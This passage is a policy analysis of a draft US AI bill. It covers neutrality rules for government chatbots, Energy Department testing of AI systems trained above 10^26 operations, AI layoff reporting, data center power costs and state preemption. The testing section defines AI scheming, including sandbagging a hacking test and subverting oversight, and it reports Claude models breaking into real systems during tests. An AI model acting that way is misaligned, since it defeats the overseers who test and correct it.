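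The truthfulness and neutrality requirements could also conflict. If someone asks an agency's chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate, the accurate answer is yes, but an official who regards climate science as dogma might call that answer biased. The draft does not specify which requirement should prevail.

The White House budget office has already told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. For sensitive uses, they can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its bias test results, and any changes made to comply with the rules of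 other governments, which would include US states.

Section 1601 would require the budget office to issue guidance within 120 days of enactment. Agencies would then put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. If a vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance would have to allow exceptions for national security systems.

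Most of this is already in the 2025 order, so the draft would mainly make it permanent. A later president could revoke the order in a day, and the budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The draft would also make some of the memo's weaknesses permanent. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. Section 1601 has no equivalent of Title VIII's independent audit. It would also let vendors demonstrate neutrality by disclosing the ideological judgments in their models, so a vendor with an openly progressive model could argue that disclosure was enough.

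Disclosure can still be valuable. In May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the model's standing instructions and began publishing those instructions. An agency that could read them would be more likely to notice such a change.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

The government can usually decide what it pays for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court let it bar clinics from giving abortion counseling within a family planning program it funded. By the same reasoning, the Department of Veterans Affairs could require a benefits chatbot to avoid political opinions, just as it could tell a contractor to leave them out of a brochure.

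The First Amendment limits that power. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups that accepted federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition affected their speech outside the program. In a 1996 case about a trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Court ruled that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work in retaliation for their speech. An agency could therefore reject a slanted model, but could not punish a company because its chief executive had criticized the president.

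Title XVI comes closer to these limits than necessary because it covers how a company "developed" a model as well as what the agency's copy does. Companies often sell the same model to the government and the public, so a rule about development could change the model for everyone. A rule covering only the version the agency uses would be safer, and a vendor could often comply by changing that version's instructions.

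The government has much less freedom to regulate private speech. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about content moderation, the majority wrote that the government may not decide the right balance of private expression in order to "un-bias" it. That year, a federal appeals court held that even a reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The California law required social media companies to tell the state how they define and handle hate speech and extremism.

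The government could answer that Title VIII requires an audit but no changes, and that chatbot output may not count as protected speech. Its argument would be strongest for the hiring tool, since rejecting an applicant is a decision about a person rather than an opinion, and weakest for a general chatbot that discusses politics. Trump's own order says federal officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work.

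### The case for audits and the risk of policing opinions

The best argument for audits is that users cannot detect this kind of bias themselves. Someone who receives a cautious answer about one politician doesn't see the warmer answer about another. Phan and colleagues argue that each biased phrase may be defensible on its own and that the pattern appears only across many answers. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could find the pattern and check the company's claims about its own tests.

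The main objection is that officials could use the audits to control opinions they dislike. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) asked who would conduct the audits, what methods they would use, and whether a new administration could turn enforcement into a weapon. Those questions were about the December summary, but the March text answers none of them. Some conservatives share the concern. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* argues that neutrality depends on who defines and enforces it. Hall, whose research found the perceived left-leaning slant, writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to measure bias or avoid "sliding into government censorship".

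Even without the power to order changes, the FTC could pressure an AI company whose audit it disliked, much as it has pressured advertising companies. President Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Three months later, the FTC let two advertising companies merge on the condition that the new company not coordinate with others to steer advertisements away from publishers because of their politics. A later Democratic administration could put similar pressure on xAI.

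Supporters could reply that if Congress does nothing, a few executives will decide how chatbots discuss politics with hundreds of millions of people. That concern is real, but confidential reports to the FTC are a poor remedy because they would inform officials without informing users. Publishing the results and the test questions would let customers and rival researchers judge the models, and would make it harder for an administration to misrepresent an auditor's findings. Mandatory publication would still face a First Amendment challenge if it covered general chatbots, so the audits would be easier to defend in court if Congress limited them to systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or investigate.

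## Federal testing of the most powerful AI systems

Title VI would have the Department of Energy itself test the most powerful AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. The department runs the national laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers and staff who handle secrets. Title VIII, by contrast, would leave the testing of AI to auditors whom the companies choose.

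Title VI repeats, almost word for word, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's office described the risks of AI as growing "unchecked and underreported". Blackburn's draft omits the bill's opening section, which set out the program's purpose of giving Congress evidence for regulating AI. That purpose helps explain why the program would collect data and write recommendations but could not reject a system.

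### The training threshold

An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each operation is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

Whether a system qualifies depends only on how much computation was used to train it. A weather-prediction model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would qualify, but a model below the threshold would not, even if it could help design a virus.

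The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution becomes law the same way a bill does, and Congress can already change any statute by passing a bill, so the secretary would gain little more than a formal way to suggest changes.

The draft also does not specify whether later training counts. California's law on catastrophic AI risks uses the same threshold but expressly includes fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ more to teach it to reason through problems, the total passes the threshold. The developer could argue that only the first run counts under Title VI, although "trained" more naturally covers both.

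### What developers would hand over

Each covered developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the department the materials it needs. These could include the system's code, training data, weights (the numbers it learned in training) and design details, as well as the software that runs it. The duty would apply to anyone who takes steps to start a training run above the threshold, so the department could request materials months before a model was finished.

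Anyone with the weights and the code can run the model, so a developer could be handing over its most valuable product. Title VI sets no rules for protecting these files. Other federal laws cover trade secrets and classified information, but keeping several companies' weights in one place would create an obvious target for spies. The department could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers where possible.

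A developer that had not complied could not "deploy" its system, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it, including by publishing open weights. The ban would not cover internal use, so a company could have an unreleased model write its software, although it would still have to cooperate with the program.

The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum, so a 30-day breach would cost at least $30 million. If a company refused to hand over its weights and also released the model, the government could argue that it had broken two rules each day and owed at least $60 million for the same 30 days. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. A large company might accept the minimum fine in exchange for a month's lead over its rivals, but it could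 not be sure the fine would be that low. The draft does not specify who would bring the case.

### Release after a bad result

Title VI's release ban would apply to developers that don't fully cooperate with testing, regardless of the results. If the department's testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, they would have to describe the risk in a formal report to the developer. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model the next day without fixing the problem, though it might later have to pay for any resulting harm under Title VII.

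The department could still delay a release. Title VI sets no deadline for testing and does not define "participate". A developer might argue that it participates once it has enrolled and answered every request, because the program only has to "offer" testing. The department might answer that participation lasts until the tests are finished, which would let it hold up a model for months by asking for more information. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline and treating the developer as compliant if the department missed it.

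A lack of funding could make the delays worse. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, and Title VI does not add any. The *Review* also called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because the duty to provide information comes with a penalty.

Testing before release is especially useful for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall the files afterward. But anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold also becomes a developer, and Title VI does not define that phrase. A startup that adapted a large open model for hospitals might have to join the program before selling its version. A foreign lab that ignored the program would be hard to fine, and an American cloud company could probably host that lab's unmodified model legally, because only a developer can "deploy" a system under Title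 VI.

### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

The program would measure how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could turn the system into a weapon. It also covers scheming and loss of control. A system meets the definition of loss of control if it does any one of the following:

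- Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming.
- Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators.
- Alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization.
- Operates beyond its intended scope.
- Pursues goals other than the intended ones.
- Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
- Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

An ordinary software error could easily qualify. An assistant that replies in English after a user tells it to reply in French has behaved contrary to its instructions. The first six of the seven items do not mention harm, though a company could argue that the word "otherwise" in the last item means that all seven require harm to humanity.

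The definition's breadth matters less than it would in a law that punished each incident, because an incident under Title VI triggers neither a fine nor a ban. But if testers counted every reply in the wrong language, Congress would learn very little from their figures on loss of control. The figures would be much more useful if the definition covered only failures that could cause serious harm.

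Some incidents would fit even a narrow definition. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Scheming means behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. A model would be scheming if it deliberately failed a hacking test so that testers would rate it safe, but not if it failed because it lacked the skill. Both failures would get the same score, so testers would need other evidence, such as a much better result when they presented the task differently.

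The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and could "potentially" modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than the best human experts, but under the draft's definition, its abilities would only have to match people's. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. If he is right, AI with the second characteristic already exists, and the department might have to consider in the program's first year whether superintelligence is close.

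### Test reports, a permanent plan and nationalization

Testers would have to use jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as those that real attackers are likely to use. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent experts. It would report the results to each developer and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and plan for emergencies. A containment protocol might describe how to disconnect a model that had started copying itself to other computers. Title VI does not require the department to publish any results.

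Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements and propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. It could also suggest a new agency.

If the president signed the act on January 1, 2027, developers' duties would start on June 30 and the plan would be due on December 27. The department would have only about six months of compulsory testing to base the plan on, plus any earlier testing that companies volunteered for.

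If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", in which the government would take ownership of AI companies or their systems. Title VI would not authorize nationalization, so Congress would need to pass another law, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners.

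The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to participate and the release ban have no end date. Read literally, they would make it illegal to release any system above the threshold once there was no program to join. A court would probably reject that reading, but giving all three the same end date would avoid the problem.

### How many systems would qualify

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had added only one more model to its list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and that estimate was speculative.

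In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80 models. Epoch AI predicted the largest training run each year from trends in spending, chip performance and the length of runs, then assumed that other runs would follow the historical pattern.

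The projection is hard to check because developers rarely publish training figures. But according to Axios, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's older H100, the cluster would pass the threshold in about a month. GPT-4's training reportedly took more than three months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

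An online analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculates that Anthropic's Mythos model took about 10²⁷ operations to train, ten times the threshold. About 30 models above the threshold by the end of 2026 therefore seems a reasonable estimate, though it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

The department might have more systems to test than that. Epoch AI counts a large training run once, but the draft defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so several products built on one model could count separately. The workload would also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, two years after leading models first reached the threshold, new ones would be trained with 25 times as much computing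 power.

### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, was a fairly good guide to capability when developers used nearly all of it to teach models to predict text. Extra training in reasoning has made it a less reliable guide. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though o1 probably took less than 10% more compute to train. GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it.

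Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold annually. The estimate depends on a subjective weighting of different capability levels. If it is right, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take fewer than 2 × 10²⁴ next year, far below the threshold.

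A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it think for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match one trained with 10²⁶. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies that each additional round of thinking helps less than the last, so developers cannot keep substituting it for training indefinitely. Title VI's definition of "computing power" includes computation used to run models, but the threshold counts only computation used to train them.

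The largest training runs still matter. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra supports that prediction. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

The threshold is therefore a decent way to choose which systems to examine first, but it is likely to miss some dangerous ones. Congress could keep it and let the secretary add any smaller system that tests show has dangerous abilities.

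### Voluntary access and export controls

Since Blackburn released her draft, the Trump administration has begun to influence the release of AI models without a new law. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Their developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

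Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, which removed both from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Everyone may have lost access because online services cannot easily check their users' nationality. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

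On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 29, Trump announced that he and AI company leaders had signed an accord on internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

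| | Title VI | The June order | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models the NSA director designates for their hacking abilities | Mythos and Fable |
| Must the company comply? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the government can obtain | Code, data, weights and other information | Early access, with confidentiality and security protections | Not an access program |
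| Can it stop a release? | Only if the developer does not cooperate | No | Yes, as happened in June |

Critics on the left and right described the administration's approach as mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, called it a de facto involuntary system of preapproval.

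Title VI would give federal testing a clearer legal basis. As Just Security explained, a president cannot create a mandatory permit system unless a law authorizes it. But Title VI would not limit export controls, so the Commerce Department could still force a company to withdraw a model that had been through the Energy Department's program.

### Objections from industry and safety advocates

Opponents of government vetting say it slows innovation and protects established companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues for standards that practitioners develop and revise through experience. The article is about the White House's plans, and its argument is weaker against Title VI because few small companies can afford a training run above the threshold. The argument is stronger for startups that modify large open models, and it will apply to more companies as training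 becomes cheaper.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could demand concessions from companies in return for approving their models, including changes to what the models can output. Title VI offers less opportunity for this than a licensing system would, because the department could not reject a model for its answers. An administration could still pressure companies by delaying testing, which is another reason to set a deadline for it.

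Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objects that compute thresholds can flag harmless systems and miss smaller ones that pose real risks. Both criticisms apply to Title VI. A supporter could answer that testing a harmless system takes its developer some time and paperwork, while missing a dangerous one could do much more harm, but that doesn't address the smaller systems that the threshold misses.

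People who worry more about dangerous AI could object that Title VI is too weak. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, says companies' voluntary reports have proven insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reporting and more information about how companies use models internally. Title VI defines adverse incidents at length but does not require developers to report them. The Energy Department could ask about an incident like Anthropic's only if it already knew that something had happened.

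A bigger weakness is that the draft doesn't give the government power to block a dangerous release. Anthropic itself has argued for that power, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which criticized the June shutdown as arbitrary. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The officials who found the nerve agent risk could then stop the release, but they would have to explain their decision and defend it before a judge.

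## Job reports, data center costs and research support

Under Title VI, the government would collect information about dangerous AI systems. Title II would have employers tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. Title XI is meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off household electricity bills. Titles IX and X would support research and voluntary testing.

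### What employers would report

Title II covers companies listed on US stock exchanges, federal agencies and any private companies the department selects. The department would have 180 days to write rules on which private companies must report, taking into account their workforce, revenue or industry. Listed companies would be covered whatever their size, but even a large private company would not have to report until the rules included it.

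Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report how many:

- employees it laid off, or contractors it dropped, because AI took over their work
- employees or contractors it took on because of AI
- positions it decided not to fill because of AI
- people it retrained because of AI

A change counts if AI caused it "in whole or in part". The department would have to publish a summary within another 30 days, release the underlying data, and analyze the net effect on jobs twice a year. The draft would require the department to protect private companies' confidential figures but has no such rule for listed companies, so the public might be able to look up a particular bank's AI layoffs.

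The form has two flaws. If a company lays someone off and doesn't refill the post, the same job fits both the first and third categories, so adding the two would count it twice. The draft also requires employers to disclose "any" AI-related effects but doesn't clearly require a report from those that had none. A missing report could therefore mean either that the company had no effects to report or that it broke the law.

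A court could impose the penalty of up to $1 million and order a company to report, and anyone who sued successfully would recover attorney fees. In federal court, plaintiffs must normally show that a violation harmed them personally. A laid-off employee could probably do that more easily than someone with no connection to the company, although in 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue over information that a campaign finance law entitled them to see.

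### One hundred support jobs

Suppose a publicly traded retailer employs 300 support agents, who each handle 100 customer questions a week. Sales fall, and the number of questions drops by 20%. In the same quarter, the retailer launches a chatbot that answers one question in six. The agents now have 20,000 questions a week instead of 30,000, so the retailer lays off 100 of them.

If the retailer counts the fall in sales first, it attributes 60 of the layoffs to lower sales and 40 to the chatbot. If it counts the chatbot first, it attributes 50 to each. Both calculations are correct, because the chatbot saves more work when there are more questions to answer.

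| How the retailer decides what to report | AI layoffs reported |
|---|---|
| AI was part of the reason for the whole cut | 100 |
| It separates the two causes | 40 or 50 |
| It reports only layoffs "substantially due" to AI, and considers sales the main cause | 0 |

The last row uses the "substantially" test from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Title II closely follows. A House version from Representative Horsford's office (2026) uses the same word. Blackburn's draft replaces it with "in whole or in part" and adds the penalty and the right to sue. Her wording makes it harder for the retailer to report nothing, but it could also make a layoff that was mostly due to sales appear to be caused by a chatbot.

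### What employers say about AI layoffs now

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). That was 21% of all announced cuts, compared with about 5% in 2025. Much of the increase in AI's share came from a fall in other cuts, as total cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, according to the firm's November report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

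AI's share of job cuts was even higher in November, at 28%, while employers attributed a third of that month's cuts to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Unemployment was only 4.1% in October. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July, the firm's Andy Challenger said AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it".

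These figures measure announcements, which can cover several years. Blumenfeld notes that Procter & Gamble said in November it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Title II would instead count what happened each quarter. But it would still depend on employers' explanations, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not support what employers were saying about AI.

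Since March 2025, New York's form for advance notice of mass layoffs has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none reported that either had. National Law Review suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies were not admitting it.

Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A chief executive may want investors to think AI has made the company more efficient, but may not want to tell a regulator that software replaced 100 people. New York's question is about as broad as Title II's "in part" test, so broad wording evidently doesn't guarantee that companies will report anything. Title II's penalty might help, but it would be hard to prove in court that the retailer should have reported 50 layoffs instead of 40.

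Supporters can reply that imperfect figures are better than press releases. Hawley said the public needs "an accurate understanding of how AI is affecting our workforce", according to Senator Warner's office (2025), and warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. If layoffs rose that quickly, even rough reports would show which industries were losing jobs first.

States are already pursuing similar disclosure rules. California passed a law in September 2026 requiring employers to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. In August, supporters of a broader reporting bill in New York urged the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, 2026, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*).

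Warner has since proposed collecting the data differently. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) would let participants voluntarily give the Labor Department combined, anonymous data on the tasks people use AI for, where they use it and how that changes. Employers wouldn't be asked to explain layoffs, but the data wouldn't show who lost a job, and the companies with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

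Title II would be more useful if it required employers to report facts they can check. The retailer could report how many support agents it had before and after it launched the chatbot, the launch date, and how many questions the chatbot answered. Government statisticians could then compare the retailer with similar ones that had no chatbot.

### How data centers affect power bills

A data center with a demand of 20 megawatts, the smallest that Title XI covers, can use as much electricity as about 16,000 homes. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

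The average household electricity price also rose, from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 16.5 cents in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. For a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the monthly cost went from about $118 to $148. Overall consumer prices rose almost as fast, so data centers can't explain most of the national increase.

Data centers can raise electricity bills by adding to the cost of the grid and by competing for power. If a utility spends $50 million on lines and equipment for a new data center and spreads the cost over 500,000 households, each household eventually pays $100, plus financing costs. When demand for power grows faster than supply, everyone pays more, including households far from a data center.

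The clearest example of the second effect comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when people need them. For the year starting in June 2025, the main price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion in payments to existing and expected data centers.

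But more demand doesn't always mean higher bills. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Once that capacity runs out, as it is doing in PJM, new demand becomes much more expensive to serve.

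### What data center companies would promise

Section 1101 directs the Secretary of Energy to make agreements with data center companies. Each company would promise to:

1. Build or buy enough new power generation to meet its new demand, pay the full cost, and add extra supply for the public where possible.
2. Pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need.
3. Negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states.
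4. Hire local people and set up training programs.
5. Work with grid operators and, whenever possible, share its backup power during shortages.

In the $50 million example, the second promise would make the company pay for the new lines. The first promise should reduce competition for power, but it sets no deadline for the new supply. If a data center opened in 2028 and its power plant in 2031, other customers could face higher prices for three years.

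A company that refuses to sign an agreement could lose federal loans, grants, land deals and tax incentives, but only if the secretary decides that the agreement is necessary to protect customers. The secretary would choose which benefits the company loses and publish the decision. Refusing could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars if it loses a major tax break, but almost nothing if it receives little federal help. The draft specifies no penalty for signing an agreement and then breaking it, so the secretary would have to write one into the agreement.

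The main objection is that the Energy Department doesn't set household electricity rates. State regulators do, and some have already gone further than Title XI. In July 2025, Ohio approved a rate for the utility AEP Ohio that makes large new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. That protects households if an AI company abandons a data center after the utility has built the lines, a risk that Title XI's promises don't clearly cover.

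A supporter could reply that states compete for data centers and may offer them cheap power, so a federal standard would stop companies from using one state's offer to get a better deal from another. That is a good reason for a minimum standard, and Title XI would come closer to providing one if every agreement included a minimum payment like Ohio's and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

### Voluntary standards, testbeds and prizes

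Title IX would write into law the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute. The center would assess AI systems and develop guidelines on topics such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the detection of AI-generated content. It could use only public information and information that companies chose to share, and it would gain no new enforcement powers.

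Companies' confidential material would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the center could see it. That would encourage companies to share information. But if a developer gave the center evidence that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the center apparently could not pass that evidence to the Energy Department, which would run the mandatory tests under Title VI. An exception for serious threats would fix this.

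The draft would also create a joint program of testbeds, facilities for running repeatable tests. A robot maker, for example, could volunteer its system for testing at a national laboratory. The testers would prioritize security weaknesses, using classified facilities if necessary. The Commerce Department would normally have to reimburse the laboratories, but Title IX provides no money for this.

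Prize competitions could reward work on problems such as explaining how AI models reach their answers, reducing their energy use or modernizing old government software. Winning companies would have to be incorporated and mainly based in the United States, and individual winners would have to be citizens or permanent residents. Congress's auditors would study whether prizes lead to inventions that would not have been made otherwise, and whether grants would work better. In ordering that study, the draft cites the wrong section number for the prize program.

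### Shared computing for researchers

University researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies use. Title X would set up a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource to give them computing, data, training and access to testbeds. Users could include students, nonprofits, government researchers and small companies with federal funding. Some access would be free, and a "significant percentage" of the computing would have to go to projects on subjects such as safety, privacy and security.

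The National Science Foundation has run a pilot since January 2024, with help from other agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Most of what Titles IX and X describe therefore already exists in some form.

| Program | What already exists | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards center | A center within the Commerce Department | A basis in law, and a group of outside advisers |
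| Testbeds | National laboratories and some classified facilities | A joint program, lasting seven years |
| Prizes | Agencies' general power to hold competitions | A list of AI priorities, and an optional program lasting five years |
| Research resource | A pilot | A permanent management office, an outside operator and a free tier |

Unless the law establishes them, a future administration could close the center or end the pilot without asking Congress. The draft would also let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the center's parent agency, use a special hiring power for 30 technical experts instead of 15.

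Participation in the center is voluntary, so the companies with the most dangerous systems may refuse to take part. The voluntary work still produces better tests, which the compulsory program could then use. This division of labor is reasonable, provided that the two programs can share what they learn.

Funding is the bigger problem for the research resource. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Title X guarantees nothing close to that. According to Blackburn's summary, the resource must be built with donations from agencies and companies. The text permits private donations and makes the services depend on funding from Congress. A cloud company could donate computing time that works best with its own products, or withdraw the donation after a year.

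Donations let the program start without waiting for a large budget, and Congress could add money later. But a safety researcher who wants to test a company's models should not have to depend on that company for computing power. Researchers who receive free computing would also still need the permissions that Title XV would require for copyrighted training data.

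## Which state AI laws the draft would override

The draft would leave almost all state AI laws in force, although Blackburn promised to replace the patchwork of state laws with one federal rulebook. Only one clause would override a whole category of state law, namely new claims over digital replicas in works such as songs and films. Other state rules would be overridden only if they conflicted with a federal rule.

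### The clauses on state law

The draft has clauses on state law in several titles and a general one at the end.

| Section | State laws it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 419(b)(6) | Suits that state attorneys general bring under state law | A breach of the platforms' federal duty of care cannot be the basis of the suit |
| 422(a)(1) | Student privacy laws | Stay in force alongside the online safety rules for minors |
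| 441 | Any law that overlaps with Title IV | Gives way only where it conflicts; states may protect minors more |
| 505(e) | Chatbot laws at least as protective of users as Title V | Stay in force |
| 721 | Users' rights under state law when AI harms them | Companies cannot take these rights away by contract |
| 734 | Any law that overlaps with Title VII | Gives way only where it conflicts |
| 1202(g) | Claims over digital replicas in expressive works | Most new claims give way; claims that exist before enactment survive |
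| 1406(b)(6) | Cases that state officials bring in state courts | May go ahead alongside the federal rules on origin labels |
| 1701 | Generally applicable laws | Stay in force despite anything else in the draft |

Courts would have to decide what counts as "greater protection to minors" under section 441. Suppose a state required platforms to let parents read a 15-year-old's messages. The state could argue that this protects her from predators, and a platform could answer that it makes her less safe if she is asking friends for help with an abusive father. The state would probably win, because Title IV does not prohibit platforms from showing parents these messages, so a platform could obey both laws.

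Section 734 would most weaken state laws that shield AI companies from liability. If a state gave immunity to any developer that published a safety plan, an injured user could still sue under Title VII, because a state can't block a federal claim. Stricter state laws would face less risk, but section 734, unlike section 441, does not expressly allow them. If a state let people sue over a defective design without having to propose a better one, a developer could argue that Congress had required such a proposal for a reason. The state could answer that Congress chose to displace only conflicting laws, and that a developer can obey both the stricter rule and the federal one.

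### New rights over cloned voices

Section 1202(g) would block most new claims but preserve existing ones, so singers in states that already let them sue over AI imitations would keep more protection than singers elsewhere.

In December, Senator Blackburn's office said the plan would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas to create a workable national standard. The March text would preempt much less. A record company that released an AI duet nationwide could still face every state-law claim available before enactment, as well as the new federal one.

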